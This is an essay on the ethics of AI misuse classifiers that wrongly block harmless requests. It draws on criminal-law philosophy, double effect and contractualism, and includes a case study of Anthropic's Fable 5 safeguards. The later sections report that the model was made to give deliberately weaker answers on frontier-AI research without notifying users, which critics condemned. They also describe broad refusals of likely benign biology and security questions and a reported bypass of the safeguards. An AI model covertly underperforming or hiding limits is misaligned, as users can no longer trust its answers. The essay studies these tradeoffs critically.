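Retributivists hold that punishment is justified only if the offender deserves it, so they forbid punishing the innocent even to achieve a great good. But Bystranowski (2017) observes in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* that any workable criminal court will convict some innocent people. If running such a court amounts to knowingly punishing the innocent, retributivists seem bound to abolish punishment.

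One response is to require near certainty before flagging anyone. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that when jurors who feel certain make mistakes, those errors are "in no sense intended". He objected to choosing an acceptable risk of error because the state would then deliberately expose defendants to it. A designer who specifies a 1% false-positive rate is choosing such a risk.

Walen answers that Tribe confuses aiming at an unjust harm with aiming at something that foreseeably risks one. Framing an innocent man uses him as a means, but a standard of proof below 100% does not require a jury to convict anyone unjustly. Any unjust conviction that results is a foreseen side effect of the policy. Walen adds that any state that punishes has chosen to put innocent people at risk, even under Tribe's standard, because it could abolish punishment instead. Tribe's argument would also condemn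 ordinary arrests, which police make on probable cause, a standard far below certainty. We don't think police who arrest an innocent suspect on good evidence have done the same thing as police who arrest someone they know to be innocent.

This is a good answer to the charge that the state intends wrongful convictions, since its plan would work better without them, but it doesn't make the prisoner a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* lists errors among the drawbacks of criminal punishment, separately from collateral harm such as families' loss of support when a relative goes to prison. The families resemble the people living beside the factory, whereas the state meant to imprison the prisoner. Walen accepts that the state wrongs an innocent prisoner and owes him compensation if it discovers the mistake, even if its officials took due care.

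Another reply, which Bystranowski attributes to some retributivists, is that the rule against punishing the innocent governs each decision separately. It forbids a judge to convict a defendant while seriously doubting their guilt, but doesn't require the state to minimise wrongful convictions overall. Mitchell Berman, as reported by the philosopher Hanna, justifies punishing the guilty by what they deserve and mistaken punishment of the innocent by its consequences. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons defends the legitimacy of a system whose mistakes are predictable in general, so long as the people running it don't know which convictions are mistaken.

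Judging each case separately can hide a lowered threshold. Bystranowski discusses proxy crimes, acts that a legislature bans because they often accompany wrongdoing, although they are not especially wrong in themselves. Suppose burglary is hard to prove, so a legislature bans carrying lock picks. Courts can then convict an innocent hobbyist with complete certainty. A company could do the same by forbidding all questions about acid vapour. The beekeeper would no longer count as a false positive, because she did ask about acid vapour, but she would still get no answer.

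### What may count in setting the standard?

Even if wrongful convictions are only foreseen, the state has to decide how many to risk. Walen rejects both requiring near certainty of guilt and simply weighing consequences. In his example, each execution of a murderer deters enough murders to save ten innocent lives. Weighing those ten lives against the life of one wrongly executed person gives a standard of proof of 1/11, or about 9%, so the state could execute people who were probably innocent. Walen thinks a state that did this would only be pretending to punish the guilty.

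Walen makes desert a condition for counting the crimes that a conviction would prevent. Until a court has established guilt, the state may not count them, either when it decides whether to punish or when it sets the standard of proof. It may weigh only the value of punishing the guilty as they deserve against the harm of punishing the innocent. Walen argues that the value of deserved punishment is real but modest, because we often admire mercy and no society spends all it could on catching criminals. Wrongful imprisonment deprives a particular person of liberty, reputation and perhaps safety. He therefore concludes that the balance strongly favours the innocent, and puts the standard of proof near the customary 90%.

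A misuse filter could not satisfy this account if its refusals were punishments. The only reason to treat a miss as 450 times as bad as a false positive is to prevent attacks, and Walen excludes that reason. He would allow a lower standard for small fines with little stigma, but suggests going no lower than about the civil standard of 50%. A threshold of 0.22% would have to be defended by arguing that a refusal is not a punishment, so the designer may count the prevented attacks from the start.

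### Kolber and Atiq on uncertainty

In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, Kolber (2018) argues that retributivists struggle to justify punishment even when guilt is clear. To punish a person justly, they must believe that he did it, and also that people have free will, that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing and that this sentence is proportionate. Kolber lists nine such beliefs. If a retributivist is 95% confident of each belief and the beliefs are independent, the confidence that all nine are true is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. That is far below the standard of proof for guilt, and Kolber sees no reason to accept more doubt about the other beliefs.

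Atiq, in *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, replies that retributivism forbids punishing people we know to be undeserving, but doesn't forbid taking the risk that they are. Someone who is only 50% sure that an offender deserves punishment doesn't know that it is undeserved. One objection is that punishing many such offenders will almost certainly include someone undeserving. With five offenders whose cases are independent, the chance that at least one is undeserving is about 97%.

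Atiq answers with the example of a vaccine that prevents a disabling disease but carries a small risk of death. If enough people receive it, it will almost certainly kill someone, but many of us would still permit it because nobody can identify the victim beforehand. Atiq concludes that harm to unidentified people counts against a policy without ruling it out, so the state can weigh that harm against the crimes the policy prevents.

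Kolber then imagines a policy that saves a million lives a year but sends 100 more innocent people to prison for life. He asks whether Atiq's retributivist would have to refuse to hear the names of the 100 if officials offered them. Atiq agrees this would be absurd. His defence covers only ignorance that does not come from a failure to inquire, and he admits it is hard to say when people are responsible for what they don't know.

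That condition is awkward for a designer. At threshold A, the filter blocks about 10,090 of a million requests. At a minute each, an employee could review them all in about 168 hours. The reviewer would miss some attacks and misjudge some innocent users, but would probably recognise many farmers and students. A company may have good reasons not to pay for this, but it can't simply say that nobody could have known which users were harmless.

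Atiq's argument also works better for doubts about free will than for doubts about facts. He tests a punishment by asking whether the person punished could reasonably object, and points out that an offender can't be certain he lacks free will. But an innocent defendant can be certain he wasn't at the scene, and the beekeeper knows why she asked about acid vapour. Atiq could instead ask what they would have accepted before they knew an error would affect them. That justifies the policy to people in general, but the beekeeper may still have a complaint about her own case.

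Kolber believes that consequentialists, who judge punishment by its results, cope better with uncertainty because they also consider the danger of failing to punish. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accepts Kolber's main criticisms of standard retributivism but argues that pure consequentialism also has problems with uncertainty.

### Quarantine instead of punishment

The philosopher Gregg Caruso doubts that anyone has the free will that retributive punishment requires, and he proposes replacing punishment with a model based on public-health quarantine. States may isolate people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong. Caruso argues that they may also detain dangerous offenders, provided that conditions are humane and restrictions go no further than safety requires. He argues that this model needs less certainty than retributive punishment, partly because the state does not intend the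 harm of detention.

Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, agrees that such detention isn't punishment but denies that its harm is "merely foreseen" in the sense that matters for double effect. Shaw imagines Albert paying Brian to lock up Charlie for ten years. Brian makes the rooms pleasant and regrets any distress, so he may not intend Charlie to suffer. But he does intend to take away Charlie's liberty, and losing ten years of liberty is itself a harm. Being detained consists in losing one's liberty, so that loss isn't a further effect of detention.

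Her argument shows that an official can't call a particular detainee's loss of liberty a side effect just because the detainee turns out to be harmless. The same goes for a wrongly refused answer or a wrongly closed account. But the argument applies to everyone the state detains, including people who really are dangerous, so it doesn't show that the state intends to detain harmless people.

Shaw does not think that intending the harm makes quarantine wrong. She distinguishes eliminative harm, which only removes a threat the person poses, from manipulative harm, which uses a person for some further purpose, such as punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot. Eliminative harm is easier to justify. But a person who is wrongly flagged poses no threat to eliminate, so the justification has to rest on the danger she appeared to pose. Shaw allows that even a small probability of harm can be enough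 when the stakes are very high. If pressing a button carried a 10% risk of destroying the world, she would have no doubt that we could use force to stop people pressing it.

### How far does the comparison with courts carry?

A court hears evidence about the person before it. Walen discusses a puzzle in which 999 of 1,000 prisoners riot and kill guards, while one stands aside. Each prisoner is 99.9% likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict them all on that figure without looking for evidence about each man. Walen would have investigators question the prisoners and look for witnesses, and would acquit any prisoner whose guilt the evidence puts in enough doubt. A filter applied to the beekeeper's message does use evidence about her, but she gets no chance to explain what she plans to do with the vapour. Courts also commonly allow appeals, and judges often give reasons, although American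 juries need not explain their verdicts. Most classifiers offer neither a hearing nor an explanation of the particular decision.

These differences weaken any attempt to justify a filter by comparing it to a court, but a filter's stakes are also lower. A conviction can send someone to prison for years, and it publicly condemns them. Ryu and Sewell (2025) argue in *Punishing to Send a Message* that punishment is justified because it expresses a fitting message. A plain refusal expresses no judgement about the user, and she can often find the answer elsewhere. Shaw thinks that how strong a measure's justification must be should depend largely on its severity, which would permit withholding an answer on much weaker evidence than imprisonment requires.

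The comparison also fails because the designer doesn't believe what the juror believes. A juror who convicts an innocent defendant thinks he is guilty, so the defendant is a mistaken target in the full sense. At threshold A, more than 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, and the designer knows it, so she can't claim to have taken the beekeeper for an attacker. She has decided to refuse requests that carry even a small chance of being dangerous, and if the scores are accurate, the beekeeper's request is one of them. Similarly, police who destroy an abandoned suitcase need not believe that it contains a bomb. They intend to destroy this suitcase without intending to destroy a harmless one, and they owe its owner a reason that holds even though she was probably innocent. "The system made a mistake" is therefore a poor defence of a low threshold, and the designer has to argue that blocking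 people who are almost certainly harmless is worth it.

### Account bans and reports to the police

Some AI systems can do more than refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes punishment as an intended burden that responds to an offence, although scholars disagree about whether an innocent person can strictly be "punished" or only victimised. A refusal based only on the risk of answering doesn't respond to an offence, but an account ban may, especially if the company imposes it for past conduct and tells the user she broke the rules.

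Some bans are closer to quarantine than punishment, as when a company suspends an account that hackers have taken over and restores it once the owner regains control. If the company keeps the ban after the danger has passed, or publicises it to frighten other users, the owner's loss of the account has become part of the purpose. Walen's argument then applies, so the company should not accept weaker evidence that a user broke the rules merely because banning her would deter others. Kolber's arithmetic also applies. Suppose a moderator is 95% sure of each of four things: that the post broke a rule, that the account's owner wrote it, that the rule is fair and that a ban is proportionate. If these are independent, the moderator can be only about 81% sure that the ban is justified.

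Reporting a user to the police resembles an arrest on probable cause. It accuses a particular person of being dangerous or criminal, but it is not itself punishment, because the company leaves the decision about guilt to others. A court may later clear the user, but by then she may have lost her job or spent a night in a cell. High stakes can justify a report on less than certain evidence, as with Shaw's button. But if the filter has already blocked the request, the company has withheld its own help, so it must justify the report by the danger that remains.

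## Does knowing the error rate amount to knowing that you will harm someone?

The designer of the chemical weapons filter knew that it would refuse harmless questions, but had never heard of the beekeeper. Kenneth Simons calls this statistical knowledge, which means knowing that an activity will very probably harm someone without knowing whom. Individualized knowledge means knowing that an act will very probably harm a particular person. Most of us treat the two very differently. We support building roads on which strangers will certainly die, but we would never run over one of them to get somewhere faster.

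### How a small risk becomes a near certainty

Suppose a better filter has a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, and that its errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. If f is the false-positive rate, the chance that the filter wrongly blocks at least one of n harmless requests is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

A user who sends 20 harmless requests has about a 1% chance of at least one wrongful block. If 500 people each send 20, the designer should expect about five wrongful blocks among the 10,000 requests, and the chance of at least one is about 99.3%.

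The designer therefore knows that the filter will wrongly block someone, but doesn't know whom. Similarly, we can be sure that somebody will win a lottery without being sure that any particular ticket holder will.

It would be odd if size alone made the designer's conduct worse. If 100 small companies each use this filter on 100 harmless requests, each has about a 5% chance of wrongly blocking anyone and can truthfully say that it will probably harm nobody. If they merge, the new company is almost certain to harm somebody, although no user faces a greater risk than before.

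### Agatha, Bertha and Eleanor

Simons examines this question in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Agatha builds a tunnel and takes every reasonable precaution, but she knows from similar projects that some workers will probably die. If the tunnel is valuable enough, she does nothing wrong by building it. Bertha also builds a tunnel, but she is less careful than she should be. She is at fault for the extra danger, but we wouldn't put her in the same category as someone who knowingly kills a man.

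Eleanor belongs in that category. She learns that continuing will crush a trapped worker, and she continues in order to save the project. Most people would judge Eleanor far more harshly than Agatha, even if more workers die in Agatha's tunnel.

The difference between intended and foreseen harm doesn't explain this judgement. Eleanor has no use for the worker's death, and her plan would succeed just as well if he crawled free. By the failure test, she only foresees his death, just as Agatha only foresees the deaths of her workers. So a designer who shows that the false positives are unintended has shown that she differs from the terror bomber, but she could still be like Eleanor.

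Simons's principles of invariant culpability explain why Agatha and Bertha don't become killers just because their projects are large. If it is justifiable to expose one worker to a given risk, it is also justifiable to expose hundreds to it on the same terms, even though someone will then almost certainly die. If each exposure is negligent or reckless, the whole series is also negligent or reckless rather than knowing killing. The merger of the 100 companies supports these principles.

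A company's size can still change which precautions are reasonable. Suppose that correcting the filter's mistake about beekeeping would cost $50,000. A company that wrongly refuses ten beekeepers a year would be spending $5,000 per beekeeper in the first year, and might reasonably use the money elsewhere, while a company that wrongly refuses 10,000 would be spending $5 per beekeeper. The larger company may be negligent for leaving the mistake in place even if the smaller one is not, because it has a weaker reason for exposing its users to the risk.

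Eleanor's case falls under Simons's special stringency principle, which holds that knowingly concentrating a high risk of serious harm on one person, or a few, is presumptively much harder to justify than spreading risk thinly over many people. For example, a driver taking two dying passengers to hospital may go somewhat faster than usual, which puts hundreds of other people at a very slight extra risk, but may not run over a man lying unconscious in a narrow lane, even though one death would save two lives. Over the years, a country's speeding ambulances will probably kill more people than that driver would have, but we don't conclude that ambulances must keep to the speed limit.

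One reason for treating concentrated risk differently is that people who share a small risk often share the benefit too. Anyone an ambulance endangers may need one someday, whereas the man in the lane would lose everything for the passengers' sake. A filter's users are like the people an ambulance endangers if each has a small chance of a wrongful refusal and all are safer from attack.

### Are there any statistical people?

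In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2006) argues that pollution kills real people, not statistical ones, whether or not anyone can name them beforehand. Moffa, in *Environmens Rea*, builds on her essay to ask whether officials could be criminally culpable for environmental decisions. He starts from the premise that law and morality everywhere condemn knowingly killing other people, and he holds that this applies even if the killer doesn't know who they are.

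Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, observes that American agencies put a price on unidentified lives when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Environmental Protection Agency used $5.8 million per life and the Department of Transportation $2.5 million. Nobody would let a man shoot his neighbour because it was worth $10 million to him, but a regulator who rejects a rule because preventing a death would cost a factory too much in effect permits the factory to kill someone for money.

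Heinzerling doubts that we care less about victims when we don't know who they are. When somebody put cyanide into Tylenol, a common painkiller, in 1982, the public response was enormous, even though nobody knew who would swallow the next poisoned capsule. Yet city dwellers walk past homeless people they can plainly see. Heinzerling suspects that we respond more to victims we identify with, and that officials may call people "statistical" because they don't identify with them. She also rejects the idea that a statistical life is merely a sum of small risks, because analysts adjust the price of such a life for the number of years the person would have left, which makes sense only if they are pricing people rather than risks.

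Simons's account withstands much of this criticism because it doesn't depend on knowing who the victim is. Eleanor would be just as culpable if she had never met the trapped worker and only heard him knocking. The Tylenol case doesn't show that Agatha is a killer either, because the poisoner intended people to die. If Heinzerling's prohibition covered every activity that will predictably kill someone, it would also forbid building tunnels and running ambulances.

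Her objection is more damaging to a designer who leaves innocent people blocked to save money. A company that declines to pay for reviewers resembles the factory that chooses not to buy a cleaner chimney. A company that accepts more refusals to prevent more attacks is weighing harm to some people against harm to others, and the people it hopes to protect are statistical too, since nobody knows who would die in an attack the filter fails to prevent. A designer who gives unidentified people less weight must also give less weight to those victims, and protecting them is most of the case for a low threshold.

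Heinzerling also points out that almost anyone in danger can be described either as an individual or as a statistic, depending on how we define the harm and its cause. The beekeeper can be counted among about 10,000 errors per million requests, which makes the refusal of her request look like bad luck. She can also be described as a person who asked about acid vapour, which the filter always blocks, and then the refusal looks like a consequence of how the filter treats that subject.

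### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This view, a form of contractualism, compares the complaints of people affected by a policy one at a time instead of adding them up.

Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, a technician at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him before the match ends only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering.

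But large construction projects, including transmitters, injure workers. If a worker suffers as badly as Jones, can he complain that the station should never have been built? Scanlon did not want to forbid such projects. In 1998, he argued that the chance of an accident affects how much care builders must take, but does not weaken an injured person's complaint. Critics replied that reasonable care will not prevent every injury, and that an injured worker will still have a stronger complaint than any viewer. On his reasoning, we would also have to give up air travel, since planes occasionally kill people on the ground.

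Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick defends this approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks we may choose it. If doctors knew from the start which 1,000 children it would fail, those children would have an overwhelming complaint, and choosing it would be wrong.

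Ex post contractualists look instead at the complaints of the people who end up harmed. A child who dies loses far more than a child who limps, so this approach favours the first vaccine. Scanlon later moved towards the ex ante view, but others have argued against it. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013), argue that if we know which choice we would make with complete information, we should make it. Anyone choosing the second vaccine already knows that a list of the 1,000 names would change her mind, whichever names were on it, so it seems strange that her choice should be permissible only because she doesn't have the list.

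An ex ante contractualist can answer that we owe a justification to actual people, not to whoever ends up on a list. Before the vaccination, a doctor can tell each child's parents that the second vaccine is the better bet for their child. If the doctor had the list, they could no longer say this to the parents of the 1,000.

Frick recognises that looking only at people's prospects would permit too much. Suppose a government chose a few people by lottery for fatal medical experiments that would save many more lives. Everyone's prospects might improve, but the policy would be monstrous. Frick therefore divides a policy into stages and requires each stage to be justifiable when someone carries it out. After the draw, the experimenters would have to kill particular people who no longer stood to gain from the policy. The vaccine has no such stage, because after giving the injections, the doctors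 do nothing further to the children it fails to protect.

When the designer chooses threshold A, each harmless request has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked. But a filter does have a later stage, because the company can still decide what to do after a request scores above the threshold. It then needs a reason to refuse the sender even though she is almost certainly harmless, and it can't justify the refusal by telling her that she was unlikely to be blocked.

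The ex post view sometimes counts against the people a filter blocks. If a miss leads to someone's death and a false positive only denies a user an answer, the refused users are in the position of the television viewers, and the person killed is in the position of Jones. If we compare complaints one at a time, no number of refused questions could outweigh that death. But when a platform closes a shopkeeper's account to spare other users some mildly offensive posts, the shopkeeper is in Jones's position and the other users are in the viewers' position.

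### When the same person is blocked every time

The statistical defence works best when errors fall at random. But a fixed classifier generally gives the same text the same score each time, so if it wrongly blocks a question once, it will generally block that question whenever anyone asks it. Even when the overall error rate is low, some people are therefore almost certain to be refused.

Suppose 50,000 people each send 20 harmless requests to a service whose filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The filter blocks about 500 of the million requests. The errors could be independent, or they could all concern acid vapour, which 25 beekeepers ask about in all 20 of their requests.

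| | Independent errors | Errors only about acid vapour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | about 500 | 500 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Users wrongly blocked at least once | about 500 | 25 |
| A beekeeper's chance of at least one wrongful block | about 1% | 100% |
| Any other user's chance | about 1% | 0% |

If the classifier's errors were independent, a wrongly blocked user could ask again, and the chance of two wrongful refusals in a row would be one in four million. But the errors depend on the question, so a beekeeper who repeats hers will get the same refusal. She could reword it, but repeatedly rewording a question about toxic vapour may make her look more suspicious.

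When errors fall repeatedly on the same people, each refusal can do more harm, because someone the service refuses every time may have to stop using it for work. But predictable errors are easier to plan for. A beekeeper who knows the chatbot will refuse can buy a manual in the spring, whereas a user who is refused at random may find out only when she urgently needs an answer.

Ex ante contractualism gives different verdicts on the two patterns. Suppose that each year a filter saves one life in a city of a million people, all of whom use the chatbot, and wrongly refuses 10,000 questions. If the refusals are spread at random, each person accepts roughly a 1% chance of losing one answer for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death. At the Environmental Protection Agency's price, that reduction is worth $5.80 to each person, so the exchange is worthwhile if an answer is worth less than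 about $580. Heinzerling would object to the price, but most people would probably accept the exchange without doing the calculation.

Now suppose the 10,000 refusals all fall on 200 beekeepers, who lose about 50 answers each. Each beekeeper still gets $5.80 worth of safety, or less than 12 cents per refusal, while everyone else gets the same safety without losing any answers. On the ex ante view, a beekeeper could reasonably reject the filter, because losing 50 answers is worse for her than a one-in-a-million risk of death is for anyone else. The ex post view would still favour the filter, since the person who would otherwise have died has a stronger complaint than any beekeeper. Concentrating the errors thus undermines the ex ante contractualist justification for statistical harm, but not every possible justification.

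To spread the risk, a designer might add some randomness to the scores. The filter could then refuse 600 different users once each, instead of refusing 25 beekeepers 20 times each. Many people would think this fairer despite the extra 100 refusals, and a refused user could usually succeed on the second attempt. But an attacker could also get through by trying again. Scores without randomness prevent this, so the designer may have good reason to keep them and make up for the beekeepers' repeated refusals in another way, such as a quick manual review.

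A filter can repeatedly flag members of the same group by mistake when their ordinary work or speech resembles what it is designed to detect, as with biologists who ask about pathogens. When the wording that triggers these errors comes from a dialect or a religion, the pattern may also amount to discrimination.

### When does the designer know whom the filter will block?

Eleanor didn't need to know the trapped worker's name. Heinzerling notes that rescuers who travelled to Turkey after the 1999 earthquake knew most of the people they found only by their cries for help. Likewise, suppose testing shows that a filter blocks every question about acid vapour, and its designer knows that a few hundred beekeepers rely on the chatbot. The designer can't name any of them but knows that the filter will block each one who asks. Since Simons's special stringency principle concerns a high risk to a person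 or a few people, the designer can no longer argue that the risk is thinly spread. The case of a group of many thousands is less clear.

A complaint makes a designer's knowledge of harm more specific. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) explains how this happens. Criminal courts often have to decide how probable a harm was. For example, a California court considered whether Marjorie Knoller had created a high probability of death by the way she kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour. Legal theorists object that the probability would be either one or zero for an observer who knew every fact. Asking what a reasonable person would have expected doesn't help much, because there is no obvious way to decide what a reasonable person knows about dogs.

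Johnson proposes calculating the probability from the facts the agent knew. He finds this approach in the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, which defines recklessness and negligence partly in terms of "the circumstances known to" the agent. A belief must be at least true and justified to count as knowledge, so a false belief can't lower the probability.

Suppose the beekeeper complains and sends proof of her occupation, and an employee confirms that the filter blocked an ordinary question. Before the complaint, the company knew only that a harmless request had a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked at threshold A. Now it knows that if she asks the same question again, the filter will almost certainly block it. The company has moved from statistical to individualized knowledge, though the filter has not changed.

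An unverified complaint is more difficult, since an attacker can also claim to keep bees. On Johnson's account, the company does not know that the claim is true, but it does know that somebody made it and that the filter blocked the question. Those facts count in the calculation even if the employee who reads the complaint wrongly dismisses it as a lie. If 40 unconnected people with long-standing accounts send similar complaints, the company has strong evidence of a recurring error, even if it has not checked their stories.

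This approach need not reward deliberate ignorance. A company that closed its complaints address would never learn whom it was blocking, but closing it would resemble the refusal to hear the names in Kolber's example of the 100 innocent prisoners. An engineer who turned off the reports is in a worse position than one who never had a practical way of finding the errors.

Even if the designer knows who will be refused, they don't intend the refusal in the sense of the failure test, although the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, treats substantial certainty of harm as a form of intent. If the company keeps refusing the beekeeper, it knows exactly whom it will harm, as Eleanor does, but a late mite treatment is much less serious than a worker being crushed. The special stringency principle concerns serious harm, so refusing a known person in this way needs a better reason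 than refusing someone at random, but it is far easier to justify than Eleanor's decision.

What the company should do depends on the available remedies. If it let everyone ask about acid vapour, an attacker might copy the beekeeper's wording, so it may reasonably decline to do that. Exempting one verified account creates much less risk, though someone could steal or sell the account. If the exemption takes a few minutes of an employee's time, the company has to justify another refusal by explaining why it won't spend those minutes on her, not by pointing out that it blocks only 1% of harmless requests.

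## Do AI companies intend to block the harmless requests their misuse classifiers catch?

Anthropic has run a filter similar to the hypothetical beekeeper's since June 2026 and has explained its choices in unusual detail. The company says it deliberately set the misuse classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to catch some requests it believes are harmless. It also says it does not intend the classifiers to block such requests. Whether both statements can be true depends on which requests the classifiers block and why.

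### Fable 5 from launch to autumn

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted organisations received the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on its answers. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so biologists were affected much more often than the average user. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called the approach "deliberately more conservative"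 in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said the technique had exposed little, because every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

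In the same announcement, the company said it sets its classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", a band it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The biology classifier was broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. An August update cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests, so Fable 5 could interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

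Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a further cut, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. For cybersecurity, the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, yet it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, which is possible with a better classifier. The company had also decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which left the classifier with less to block.

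Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, covers Fable 5.2 and still describes the blocks as "intentionally broad". It advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

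### The limits that users could not see

One of the original safeguards worked differently. Fable 5 would answer requests about developing the most advanced AI models, but less well than it could and without notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original wording, in which Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The company expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

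Researchers found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects their reactions. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects essay, found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and mostly criticized the hidden one.

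Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with "very few false positives", but it now called this the wrong tradeoff. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether. Lambert credited Anthropic for acting quickly but thought it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

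Anthropic plainly intended to weaken the answers, because its plan would have failed if Fable 5 had helped rival developers as well as it helped everyone else. Critics suspected that the real purpose was to protect Anthropic's lead, but even the stated purpose, to avoid speeding up other developers' work, made well-meaning developers targets. When the system mistook a student's small project for frontier research, however, weakening her answer slowed no rival, so the company foresaw that harm but did not intend it.

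The episode also shows why counting false positives is not enough to measure the harm to users. The hidden safeguard affected fewer harmless users, but each could be worse off than someone who was told that Fable 5 wouldn't help. Without a notice, a user may spend a week building on a deliberately poor answer instead of looking elsewhere.

### Three kinds of harmless request

In a post just after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual use means the same help can serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic said the classifiers are "not intended to block" benign uses such as debugging, and that any such blocks are probably false positives within the safety margin.

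The harmless requests that these classifiers block fall into three kinds:

- **Scoring errors.** A student asks why her photo-sorting script keeps crashing, and the classifier scores the question as a request for malware. It has misread what she wants.
- **Margin blocks.** A shop owner asks how to repair a known weakness in his website. The classifier scores the request as probably harmless, but not as clearly harmless, and the company has told it to block anything short of that.
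- **Dual-use exclusions.** A virologist asks how to grow a virus for a live vaccine. The classifier correctly recognises a question about growing viruses, which the company has decided to withhold from ordinary users.

We can separate these cases by imagining a classifier that always understands what a request asks for. The student would get her answer. The shop owner would too, because the company says it would prefer to allow many of the uses in the margin. The virologist would still be blocked, because an attacker could send the same question. The company says of high-risk cybersecurity work that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization.

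The company merely foresees the student's block, because it has no use for the mistake.

The shop owner's case explains how the company can make both statements. It is describing the categories it wants the classifiers to recognise when it says it doesn't intend them to block benign uses, and how much doubt it will tolerate when it says it deliberately catches likely benign requests. It has decided to refuse requests like the shop owner's even though it believes nearly all of them are harmless. Like the police with the abandoned suitcase, it intends to refuse this request but doesn't intend to refuse a harmless one.

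The virologist has the strongest case for saying that the company intended to block her. If Fable 5 had answered her, the company would have counted that as a failure of the safeguard, however honest she was. The policy is to withhold such answers, so losing the answer is not a side effect of it, just as Shaw argued that losing one's liberty is not a side effect of detention. However, the company intends to withhold the answer because she is an unverified user, not because she is an honest scientist. It is setting up programmes to give vetted biologists access, which would make no sense if it wanted to stop honest research.

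A virologist whose harmless request is blocked is a false positive in the usual sense. But the system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and the company intends to block virology, so she isn't one under its definition. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 harmless biology requests, 300 of them about virology. Under the company's definition, only 700 are false positives. If 200 of those concerned genetics and the company decided to block genetics too, the count would fall to 500, even though the classifier would still block all 1,000 requests.

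### What is the safety margin for?

Anthropic gives two reasons for blocking requests in the margin. The first is that each request has a small chance of being harmful. The second is that blocking them protects against other requests, because fewer dangerous ones slip through, and someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material that is very unlikely to be harmful. The second reason is more troubling, because if the company refuses the shop owner in order to stop somebody else, it may be using him as a means.

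When police find a suspected bomb, they close the surrounding streets, which can keep a resident from going home to collect her medicine. Her exclusion is a side effect and isn't useful in itself, because the cordon still works if police escort her in. Firefighters who cut a firebreak through an orchard to protect a town do need the trees gone, since the fire will cross if they leave them standing. The orchard owner's loss is therefore a means of saving the town.

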